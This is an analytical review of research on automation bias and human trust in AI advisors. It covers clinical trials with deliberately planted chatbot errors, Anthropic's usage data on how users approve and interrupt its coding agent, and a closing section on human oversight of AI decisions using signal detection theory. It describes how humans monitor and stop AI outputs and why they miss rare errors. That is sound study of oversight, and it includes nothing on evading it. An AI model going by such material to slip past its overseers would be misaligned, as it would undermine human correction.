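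The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. It was also wrong in 30 percent of the main set, far more often than a hospital would probably accept. The study's averages don't show whether a radiologist who caught one wrong suggestion examined the next one more carefully.

### How far experience protects

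Experience seems to protect doctors better against some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On those scans, the share of readings that found nothing remarkable fell from 63.3 percent without AI to 23.3 percent with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60.0 to 46.7 percent among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63.3 percent among very experienced readers.

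With only about three readers at each level, one unusually stubborn expert could have accounted for much of the difference. But experts could plausibly resist this kind of error because they can recognise a harmless variation in a blood vessel, and a false mark shows them exactly where to look, whereas an all-clear gives them no particular spot to inspect.

Doctors using AI may also be more confident in their judgments than the accuracy of those judgments justifies. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed 62.5 percent of cases correctly when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence was higher with the system than without it and did not vary with whether the system was right. The paper calls the increase in confidence significant, although the *p*-value was .058, just above the usual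 threshold of .05.

Part of the apparent effect of experience can come from how researchers score answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Like the scoring method that Schemmer and colleagues criticise, this rule includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Less experienced doctors make more such mistakes, so they would look more susceptible to AI even if it did not influence them.

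### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A mammography system suggests a category, but a chatbot can also supply the reasoning that leads to a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

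The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The other half received unaltered recommendations.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final diagnosis and for their proposed next steps. A physician could therefore choose the wrong diagnosis and still get a fairly good score.

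The group with planted errors scored an average of 73.3 percent, and the other group scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the groups averaged 76.1 and 90.5 percent respectively, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same recommendation. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who didn't consult it could hardly have been misled, so the loss among those who did would be about

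28 / 0.7 = 40 points

This calculation assumes that the errors didn't change how physicians treated the correct recommendations. A physician who noticed an error might have become suspicious of ChatGPT and rejected good advice on a later case. Some of the 14-point loss would then come from distrust rather than overreliance. A similar share of physicians used ChatGPT in both groups, so there is no sign that the errors made them stop, but someone who consulted it once and then gave up on it would presumably still count as a user.

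The trial could help separate these effects because the cases came in random order. Researchers could compare scores on the unaltered recommendations before and after each physician saw a first flawed one, with the other group as a control. They would also need to know whether the physician noticed the flaw.

The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong recommendations than with right ones, but not whether they would do better without ChatGPT. It also had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training clearly didn't fully protect physicians from wrong recommendations, but it may have reduced the harm.

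### Warning doctors about a particular answer

A later trial tested whether warnings at the moment of decision help physicians already trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 such physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all of them received three recommendations with serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

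Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The paper suggests that this approach could preserve clinical judgment, but the scores don't establish that physicians used their own judgment more, because they may have relied on the traffic light instead of the recommendation. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating together, so the result can't show which of them helped.

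This kind of warning may catch planted errors unusually easily, because the other models had no particular tendency to repeat them. When a language model makes a natural mistake, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### What doctors do after learning of an error

The chatbot trials compare groups, but a few other medical studies follow each participant through a series of right and wrong recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel that relied on self-reported professions. Each participant judged 21 cases, each with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The first four recommendations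 were right and the next two were wrong.

For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been right, and gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one. They accepted 84 percent of the correct recommendations and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Overall, they accepted 66 percent of the recommendations, although the advisor was right only 48 percent of the time.

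This is not necessarily a failure to learn. Under the Bayesian model of the driver and her app, someone who starts out expecting 90 percent accuracy, and gives that expectation the weight of ten observations, would still expect 19/31, or 61 percent, after all 21 cases. If they couldn't judge a recommendation by its content, accepting it would still seem more likely to be right than rejecting it. But participants could often judge the content, since before they learned the answer they trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale.

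Trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point from the first case to the last. The decline appeared in only one of the study's two series. The other series used different cases and gave participants 45 seconds for each, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Choudhury and colleagues also found that people who trusted one recommendation more tended to trust the next one more. This is little evidence of how people react to an error, because participants rated the first recommendation before learning whether it was right. A better test would compare how often participants accepted a recommendation immediately after learning that the previous one was wrong and immediately after learning that it was right.

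*Adjust for Trust* comes closer to measuring reliance after visible errors because its participants rated their trust after seeing the right answer. Besides experiments with laypeople, it included one in which 20 doctors each made 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust after the previous case was high, and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40 percent otherwise.

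The doctors' behaviour therefore matched the trust they had just reported. But the analysis pooled decisions from all the doctors, so some of the pattern may come from differences between doctors. A doctor who distrusts AI would often report low trust and reject the advice, even if no error had changed her mind. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each doctor with herself before and after an error.

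Other studies had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing about as well as expected. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found that both student and qualified radiographers reported less trust than at the beginning of the study. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

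The first two findings concern attitudes and the last concerns behaviour, so they may be compatible. The order of the suggestions would also have made little difference if the physicians didn't notice which ones were wrong. The medical evidence doesn't yet include a comparison of doctors who have just caught an AI error with similar doctors whose AI has been right so far.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

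Software developers who work with a coding agent see its mistakes in their own projects, and the company that runs the agent can record what the developers do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files, change code and run commands. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can also turn on auto-approval, which lets it act without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works.

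Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

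Anthropic explains the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch on auto-approval, they have to interrupt to stop the same action. Taken separately, the rise in auto-approval looks like growing trust and the rise in interruptions like growing distrust.

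Suppose one action in a hundred is a mistake that the user would recognise, and each turn consists of ten actions. A user who approves actions one by one refuses the mistakes and never interrupts. With auto-approval, the same user would interrupt about 10 percent of turns (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even though her alertness and her opinion of the agent have not changed.

The change in supervision could even explain the entire rise in interruptions. Imagine that users interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve actions themselves and 21 percent when they don't. If auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent of sessions of equal length, the overall rate of interruptions rises from

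0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 percent

to

0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9 percent

although nobody has become more watchful. Anthropic could test this by reporting the rate of interruptions separately for sessions with and without auto-approval.

Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent actively. The increase alone doesn't show this, because the interruption rate depends on both how many mistakes the agent makes and how many of them users notice, and Anthropic doesn't know how many it makes. Users with auto-approval could interrupt more often and still miss most of the mistakes. The Decoder instead emphasizes that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

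Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the default setting to their preferences as they get to know the agent. Improvements in the agent matter too. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

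The comparison by experience also has the problem that it includes only people who kept using the product. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Someone who gave up on Claude Code after it deleted an important file would be missing from the experienced group. Errors could therefore have driven many users away even though auto-approval rose among those who stayed.

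Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that users can safely give its agent more freedom. Outsiders can't check the private sessions behind the figures. Anthropic describes the limitations fairly thoroughly, but independent researchers would need access to similar data to confirm the trends.

### When a coding session runs into trouble

A second analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at what happens after something visibly goes wrong. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task and checked for signs of trouble, such as error messages, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

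Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of those with novices failed without any code being written, compared with 5 to 7 percent of those with more knowledgeable users. The share that succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, rose from 4 percent for novices to 15 percent for experts. Experts also let the agent do more at a time, with each message leading to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices.

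Knowledgeable users delegated more and were less likely to give up after a problem. They may have been better at telling whether a failure was minor, or at explaining to the agent how to fix it. In the medical experiments, expertise mainly helped people reject wrong advice. Here it also seems to help them keep using an agent that has made a mistake but is still useful.

However, the ratings may exaggerate this advantage. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A developer who missed the agent's mistakes would therefore look less expert, and the session would be more likely to fail for the same reason. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the two ratings.

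A novice who gives up on a session hasn't necessarily given up on the agent, and might return the next morning with another task. The analysis doesn't follow individual users from a failed session to their next one, where a change in reliance would appear.

Unlike the medical experiments, the usage records cover people working on projects they care about, with an agent they chose, some of them for months. But nobody assigned the errors at random, and Anthropic can't tell whether a finished program is correct or whether anyone ever used it. The doctors applied their expertise to cases with known answers, but the cases were written for the experiment or came from past patients, so a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody.

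Software development partly combines these advantages, because automated tests can reveal some mistakes within seconds. Anthropic has records of failed tests and approval settings, although its two reports don't connect them. Researchers could check whether a user who relied on auto-approval returns to approving actions by hand after a failed test, and how many sessions pass before she switches back. They could compare her with users of similar experience whose tests passed. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because harder tasks cause more failures and may also make people more careful.

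## What realism and stakes change in the results

After seeing an advisor make mistakes, people in these experiments rejected a forecaster that outperformed them, followed a robot that had just got lost, or looked up from a video for a few minutes before going back to it. The table compares eight of the cases.

| Case | Participants | What they could lose | How they saw the error | Alternative to the advisor | Measure | Result |
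|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA forecasts (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 361 people in a university laboratory | About 40 cents | True answer after each forecast | Their own forecasts | One bet | Share betting on the model fell by about 40 points |
| Chatbot with feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 123 students | Nothing | Right answer after each conversation | Their own guess | Switch rate | 61% followed an advisor that had always been wrong, 95% one that had always been right |
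| Warehouse robot (Esterwood and Robert) | 400 people online | Points towards a $5 bonus | Serial number didn't match | None, since they judged every box themselves | Trust ratings | Ratings changed for the worse after each error, compared with a faultless robot |
| Simulated office fire (Robinette and colleagues) | 114 people online | Survival in the game | Robot took a detour | Marked exit in view | Exit chosen | 24% followed after a detour, 71% after direct guidance |
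| Staged fire (Robinette and colleagues) | 26 volunteers, mostly students | Apparently their safety | Robot went into the wrong room | Doorway through a smoky corridor | Exit chosen | Everyone followed |
| Driving simulator (Ebinger and colleagues) | 40 drivers | Nothing beyond a simulated crash | Car left its lane | Driving by hand | Trust ratings, gaze, takeovers | Trust fell by about a third, then recovered |
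| Drone formation (Lyons and colleagues) | 13 fighter pilots | Success of a simulated attack | Drone lagged behind, and a colleague reported it if the pilot didn't | Three other drones | Trust ratings, choice of drone | No significant loss of trust in the other drones |
| Clinical cases (Choudhury and colleagues) | 68 nurses and physicians | 10 points per case | Right answer after each case | Their own judgment | Acceptance, trust ratings | Accepted 50% of wrong recommendations |

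Realism combines several things that can vary separately. One is immersion, meaning how far a task surrounds people with the sights, sounds and pressures of the situation it represents. Others are the stakes, time pressure, the advisor's physical presence, the participants' skill and whether they learn the right answer. The staged fire, with its smoke and alarm, seems more realistic than a bet on students' success, but its volunteers had nothing real to lose, while the forecasters, who saw only numbers, lost money when they chose badly.

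If each of these six features were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The measures also differ. The staged fire tested whether volunteers followed a robot, while the driving simulator measured trust. This may be why the error appeared to matter only in the simulator, although both settings were immersive. A driver whose trust had fallen by a third might still have followed the robot to the exit, and a volunteer who followed it might have rated it much lower than before.

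### Higher stakes and more checking

To measure the effect of stakes, researchers have to vary what people can lose while keeping the task the same. Hösterey did this in virtual reality for a doctoral dissertation. Participants played a technician who had to cross a ramp to repair a transmitter on another planet. Before stepping out, they used four instrument readings to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp, and chose a protective coating if it would. With the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't turn back in time fell. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some blocks of trials and 70 metres in others.

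The 65 participants in the main comparison had automated help. For 31 of them, the system narrowed six harmful atmospheres to three, so they still had to check some readings. For the other 34, it named the exact atmosphere and the right coating. These participants could skip the checks, although they were instructed to always verify the diagnosis.

At both heights, people who received the complete diagnosis checked fewer of the necessary readings than the other group. The gap was 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres, so the greater height reduced it by about a quarter. Nearly all of the change came from the people who could skip the checks. Reported trust in the system did not differ between the two heights.

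It makes sense that people checked more without trusting the system less. The warehouse checker from the discussion of apologies spends 0.4 points' worth of time reading a serial number and loses 2 points if she approves a wrong box, so she should check if she thinks the robot is less than 80 percent reliable. If she lost 20 points for a wrong box, she should check if she thinks it is less than 98 percent reliable, because 20 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.4. Someone who thinks the robot is 90 percent reliable would therefore skip the check when the loss is 2 points and make it when the loss is 20, without changing her opinion of the robot.

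The analysis left out three participants who never checked a reading. They relied on the system most, and the height of the ramp evidently made no difference to whether they checked. The remaining participants got used to the 70-metre ramp, which felt less risky by the last block than it had at first. Because the system was always right, the experiment shows only how stakes affect checking before people see an error.

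Earlier experiments had created risk in other ways, with mixed results. In a 2010 study by Perkins and colleagues, people relied less on an automated route planner when the scenario described greater driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people in a military navigation task favoured an automated tool over a human adviser when an attack was more likely. But the human's advice in that condition always contradicted the record of past attacks and came without explanation, so participants had good reason to ignore it. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. Those participants felt more at risk, but the threat had no overall effect on their trust, attention or performance.

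Stakes may also affect how closely behaviour follows trust. Trust mediates the effect of reliability on behaviour if an unreliable system lowers people's trust and that lower trust makes them follow it less. Chancey and colleagues (2017) found this mediation only among participants who expected to stay longer without extra pay if they performed poorly. Hösterey tested trust measures for mediation and found it only for a single-question rating, and only under risk.

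The dissertation concludes that trust measures predict behaviour only when the situation involves risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing behaviour. The second claim is safer, because showing that risk is necessary requires testing whether the link between measured trust and behaviour differs between conditions. That link can be statistically significant in one condition and not in another even when its strength is nearly the same in both.

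### Choosing the human when more is at stake

People don't always decide better when more depends on the decision. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues had 143 students in Germany play a businessperson who had to provide a service using either an algorithm or a human expert. Each student saw one of six services and learned that the algorithm succeeded in 70 percent of cases and the expert in 60 percent. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

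Forty-nine percent of participants chose the expert over the algorithm for driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files, compared with 29 percent for matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather (*p* = .014). The probability of choosing the algorithm was 3.9 percentage points lower for each additional point of perceived seriousness on a ten-point scale.

However, the services differed in how common automation already was as well as in seriousness, so participants may have believed the 70 percent figure for weather forecasts but not for self-driving cars. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they grouped the services by how common automation was, the difference was almost significant too (*p* = .056).

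In a follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by using a single scenario. They asked 150 students whether a company should take advice from a management consultant or a computer program, again with success rates of 60 and 70 percent. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company, and the other half read that a mistake could destroy it. In the first group, 17 percent chose the consultant, compared with 31 percent in the second.

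The paper reports this difference as significant at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard (*p* = .056). A rough 95 percent confidence interval is about 0 to 27 percentage points. The difference was larger among the 99 business students (12 versus 36 percent). Among the other 51, the published figures imply a difference in the opposite direction, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 when a lot was. These groups are small, but their results provide no evidence that the effect extends beyond business students.

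Earlier studies are also divided. Filiz and colleagues cite work by Castelo and others in which people's distrust of algorithms varied with the task. They also cite Renier and others, who varied how badly an algorithm's mistake hurt someone, for example by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found no effect on aversion to the algorithm.

The virtual reality and business experiments both suggest that people rely less on automation when more is at stake. On the ramp, relying less meant making an extra check that would have caught an error, while in the business scenarios it meant accepting a success rate ten percentage points lower. Participants in the business scenarios had no option to use the algorithm with someone checking its work, which many careful people would probably want for an MRI scan.

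Neither business experiment showed participants an error. The closest evidence on stakes after a visible error comes from Robinette and colleagues' virtual mazes, where a failure reduced later use of the robot much more when people played for survival than when they played for a bonus. The gap of 32 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But these were two separate experiments, and the larger effect occurred when participants imagined their survival was at stake rather than playing for a real dollar.

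### One serious mistake in fourteen pictures

Mistakes within the same task can also differ in severity. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 pictures that an AI had supposedly classified. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. In most groups, the AI flagged one harmless picture as dangerous, either on the first picture, on the last or at a random point. The control groups saw no mistake. Other people had rated the possible mistakes beforehand as severe or not severe.

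Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last picture. When the mistake came last, trust averaged 2.72 after a severe mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Over all positions, the effect of severity was small. Ratings averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. The paper gives an effect size (partial η²) of 0.04, but its own test statistic implies a smaller one:

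4.28 / (4.28 + 348) = 0.012

Severity accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. The severe mistakes may also have been more blatant, which could itself lower trust.

Freel and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of late errors partly to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. Recovery could explain it equally well, because participants who saw the mistake first went on to watch 13 correct classifications before giving their only rating.

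The paper also concludes that higher stakes make severe errors more harmful, because the significant differences between groups appeared only in the military role. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake on the last picture lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role. The smaller drop was not significant with about 23 people per group, but this doesn't show that the two drops differed significantly. In the main analysis, the role had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with severity and timing.

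### Immersion without a predictable effect

Everyone followed the robot in the staged fire, perhaps because the experiment was immersive, but another immersive experiment had the opposite problem. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual reality maze with an autonomous drone and chose in each room whether to take its advice. The researchers wanted to compare the effects of an error and a deliberate choice by the drone, but too few participants followed its advice for the planned analysis.

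Neither experiment could show how much an error changes reliance, because everyone followed the robot in one and too few people followed the drone in the other. Researchers can avoid both problems by adjusting the task in a trial run until perhaps two-thirds of people follow a reliable advisor.

Experiments that change the setting but keep the task give better evidence of the setting's effect. Holbrook and colleagues replaced a physical robot with a projection and found that students deferred to the projection about as often. Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, asked 43 people whether to carry out a driving task manually or delegate it to an automated agent, in a city, a hospital or a warehouse. Both the setting and the degree of risk significantly affected their decisions. A result from a warehouse may therefore not hold in a hospital,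 even if the machine does much the same job and the experiment is equally immersive.

### Whether trust requires something to lose

Low-stakes experiments may not measure trust at all. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers on people's trust in AI systems that help them decide. They identify vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude as three elements of trust, and found that the experiments did not fully build these into their procedures. They warn that some experiments may have captured something other than trust.

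By definition, trust requires vulnerability, so a person with nothing to lose can't display it. She can still believe that the advisor is usually right, and she may report that belief as trust on a questionnaire. Freel and colleagues similarly distinguish confidence in an AI's abilities from trusting it with a critical decision.

The ramp experiment partly tests this objection. If people answer a trust question differently once they are vulnerable, ratings should have changed between half a metre and 70 metres, but they didn't. Participants may have been reporting how reliable they thought the system was in both cases. Their behaviour did change, and the mediation results suggest that ratings and behaviour may be more closely linked under risk. So the evidence supports a narrower objection, that a trust rating from a task without consequences is a poor guide to what people would do if their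 choices had consequences.

The gap between ratings and behaviour in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments fits this narrower objection, because nothing depended on their participants' answers.

The objection is weaker against measures of behaviour. Someone who changes her answer to match the advisor's has relied on it, whether or not her attitude counts as trust. Stakes could still change how often she does so, but experiments can measure that. The definition also doesn't specify how much a person must have at stake. A chocolate was enough in the guessing game with the humanoid robot, and it would be strange if we could learn nothing about trust from the same experiment without the chocolate.

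### Why low-stakes tasks are still useful

Low-stakes tasks cost little to run, so studies can include many people. Suppose 80 percent of people follow an advisor that has made no mistakes and 60 percent follow one that has. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers need about 80 people in each group. To detect a drop from 80 to 70 percent with the same probability, they need about 290 per group. Researchers can recruit that many people through online platforms, but the main staged-fire experiment had 13 per group.

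Repeated errors are also easier to study when little is at stake. A fire alarm can surprise each volunteer only once, and the fear of a virtual fall wears off. Long headset sessions tire people, which limits how many errors researchers can include. By contrast, Choudhury and colleagues could show each clinician 21 recommendations and reveal the correct answer each time.

Low-stakes results may carry over to high-stakes settings better than critics expect. On the ramp, people with a complete diagnosis checked less at both heights, so an experiment run only at half a metre would have found the right direction for this effect but somewhat exaggerated its size. However, this is one effect in one task, and a low-stakes experiment can't reveal behaviour that depends on fear or confusion, such as overlooking an exit sign because a robot with flashing lights is pointing somewhere else.

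### One task, one error and eight groups

Researchers could separate the effects of stakes and immersion by varying them independently while giving everyone the same task and the same sequence of right and wrong advice. The ramp task would suit this. Half of the participants would see it on an ordinary monitor and half through a headset, with the ramp always half a metre high. A wrong coating would cost half of each group 10 cents of their bonus and the rest €10. Money keeps the stakes the same on the monitor and in the headset, whereas a 70-metre drop is probably much less frightening on a monitor.

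The system would give 12 correct diagnoses. On the thirteenth trial, it would give a wrong diagnosis to half of the people in each of the four combinations and a correct one to the rest. The experimenter would then reveal the right answer to everyone before they chose a coating, so that everyone in the error groups saw the same mistake and nobody lost money because of it. The system would then give another 12 correct diagnoses. On every trial, the program would record how many of the necessary readings participants checked and whether they used the recommended coating.

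Comparing the groups that saw an error with the groups that saw no error would show how much the error increased checking in each combination of stakes and immersion. If the increase were 10 percentage points at low stakes and 25 at high stakes, both on the monitor and in the headset, only stakes would affect how strongly people reacted to the error. If the larger increase appeared only with a headset and €10 at risk, the stronger reaction would require both.

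Researchers would have to choose the amounts carefully, because stakes that are too high or too low can hide the effect of an error. If a user's estimate of the system's reliability falls from 90 to 82 percent, she should start checking only if checking stops being worthwhile somewhere between those two figures. With the warehouse checker's numbers, she wouldn't check before or after the error if a mistake cost 2 points, and would check both times if it cost 20. At 2.7 points, checking stops being worthwhile at about 85 percent reliability, so the error would change her behaviour. Researchers could use a trial run to find amounts at which people check some readings but not all.

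The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If the change in checking has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across people, detecting a 20-point difference between the error's effects at high and low stakes would take about 35 people per group, or 280 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,130, half of them in headsets. Hösterey needed only 65 people because each of them worked at both heights, but that wouldn't work here because someone who has seen the error at low stakes will remember it at high stakes. Several laboratories would probably have to share the work. Each further factor, such as a time limit or a physically present robot, would double the number of groups.

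## Can these experiments test human oversight?

In most of the experiments so far, an advisor offered an answer and the participant decided whether to use it. A forecaster who ignored the model's advice, for example, would use her own forecast. Human oversight is different because the system's decision takes effect unless someone stops it. If an AI system decides applications for housing benefit, a caseworker has to look through its decisions and stop the wrong ones.

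Someone who stops using an advisor therefore loses only its help, but a caseworker who stops trusting the system still has to review its decisions, and more carefully than before. The switch rate can't show how well she reviews them, because she may have no answer of her own to compare with the system's and has to suspect an error before she can correct it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which includes stopping or overriding the system. A realistic test of both needs at least six features, and earlier experiments had only some of them.

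| Feature | Why it matters | An earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | People overlook more errors when errors are rare | 12 of the 40 main suggestions to radiologists were wrong |
| Unannounced errors | A warned overseer looks harder | A colleague told the fighter pilots about the faulty drone if they didn't report it |
| A duty and a means to intervene | Distrust alone prevents no harm | Nobody in the staged fire had the job of supervising the robot |
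| A cost for false alarms | Otherwise, stopping everything earns a perfect score | Rejecting a correct box cost a point in the warehouse |
| Long sessions | Attention fades | The simulated drives lasted about 15 minutes each |
| Competent overseers | A person can't correct what she doesn't understand | The chatbot experiments used questions that people tend to get wrong |

The driving simulator experiment came closest to testing human oversight, because drivers had to notice and correct the swerves without warning. But a car leaving its lane is obvious, so the experiment tested how drivers respond to an error more than whether they notice one.

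### Hits, false alarms and rarity

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan. The theory requires both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that she stops. Neither rate means much without the other, because someone who stops everything has a hit rate of 100 percent.

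If errors are rare, most of the decisions that even a good overseer stops will be sound. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions if the caseworker catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly stops 5 percent of sound decisions.

| | 1 error in 200 | 3 errors in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions stopped | 40 | 2,400 |
| Sound decisions stopped | about 498 | 350 |
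| Share of stops that are justified | 7% | 87% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but when errors are rare, she stops about 12 sound decisions for every wrong one. Her work is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless stop.

The benefit of oversight also depends on how accurately the caseworker decides the cases she stops. If she decides all 538 herself and gets 10 percent wrong, she makes about 54 errors. With the 10 system errors she missed, the total is 64, compared with 50 for the system alone. She reduces the number of errors only if she is wrong in less than about 7 percent of the cases she stops. Oversight could still be worthwhile if the system's errors were much more harmful than hers, but an experiment that reports only the hit rate would not show that total errors had increased.

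### Why laboratories plant so many errors

If an AI advisor errs once in every 200 decisions, a session of 40 decisions contains 0.2 errors on average, and 82 percent of sessions contain none. To estimate a hit rate of about 80 percent to within 8 percentage points, researchers need about 100 errors. Collecting that many would take 500 sessions, so researchers plant errors much more often.

Research on visual search has the same difficulty. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard laboratory search task has a target in half of the trials. Raising the target rate makes experiments practical, but it also changes how people search.

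*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first demonstrated this. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. If the caseworker's detection changed in the same way, a laboratory test with errors in half of the decisions would predict that she misses three or four of the 50 errors above, but she would actually miss about 15.

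Professionals also show this low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from radiologists and American airport security staff, and from drivers, who are less likely to notice hazards when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for these rates, since real weapons and tumours can also be hard to see.

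### Why people miss rare errors

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who rarely see a target tend to answer "negative" more often. They may be demanding stronger evidence before they report one. In signal detection theory, this is a change in the criterion, which is how suspicious something has to look before a person acts. The person's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones, can stay the same.

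A standard measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The caseworker's *d*′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. If she becomes more reluctant to stop decisions but her sensitivity stays the same, a fall in her hit rate from 80 to 60 percent goes with a fall in her false-alarm rate from 5 to about 1.3 percent. In 10,000 decisions with 50 errors, she then catches 10 fewer errors but makes about 370 fewer needless stops. Unless a missed error is more than 37 times as harmful as a needless stop, she has made a sensible adjustment.

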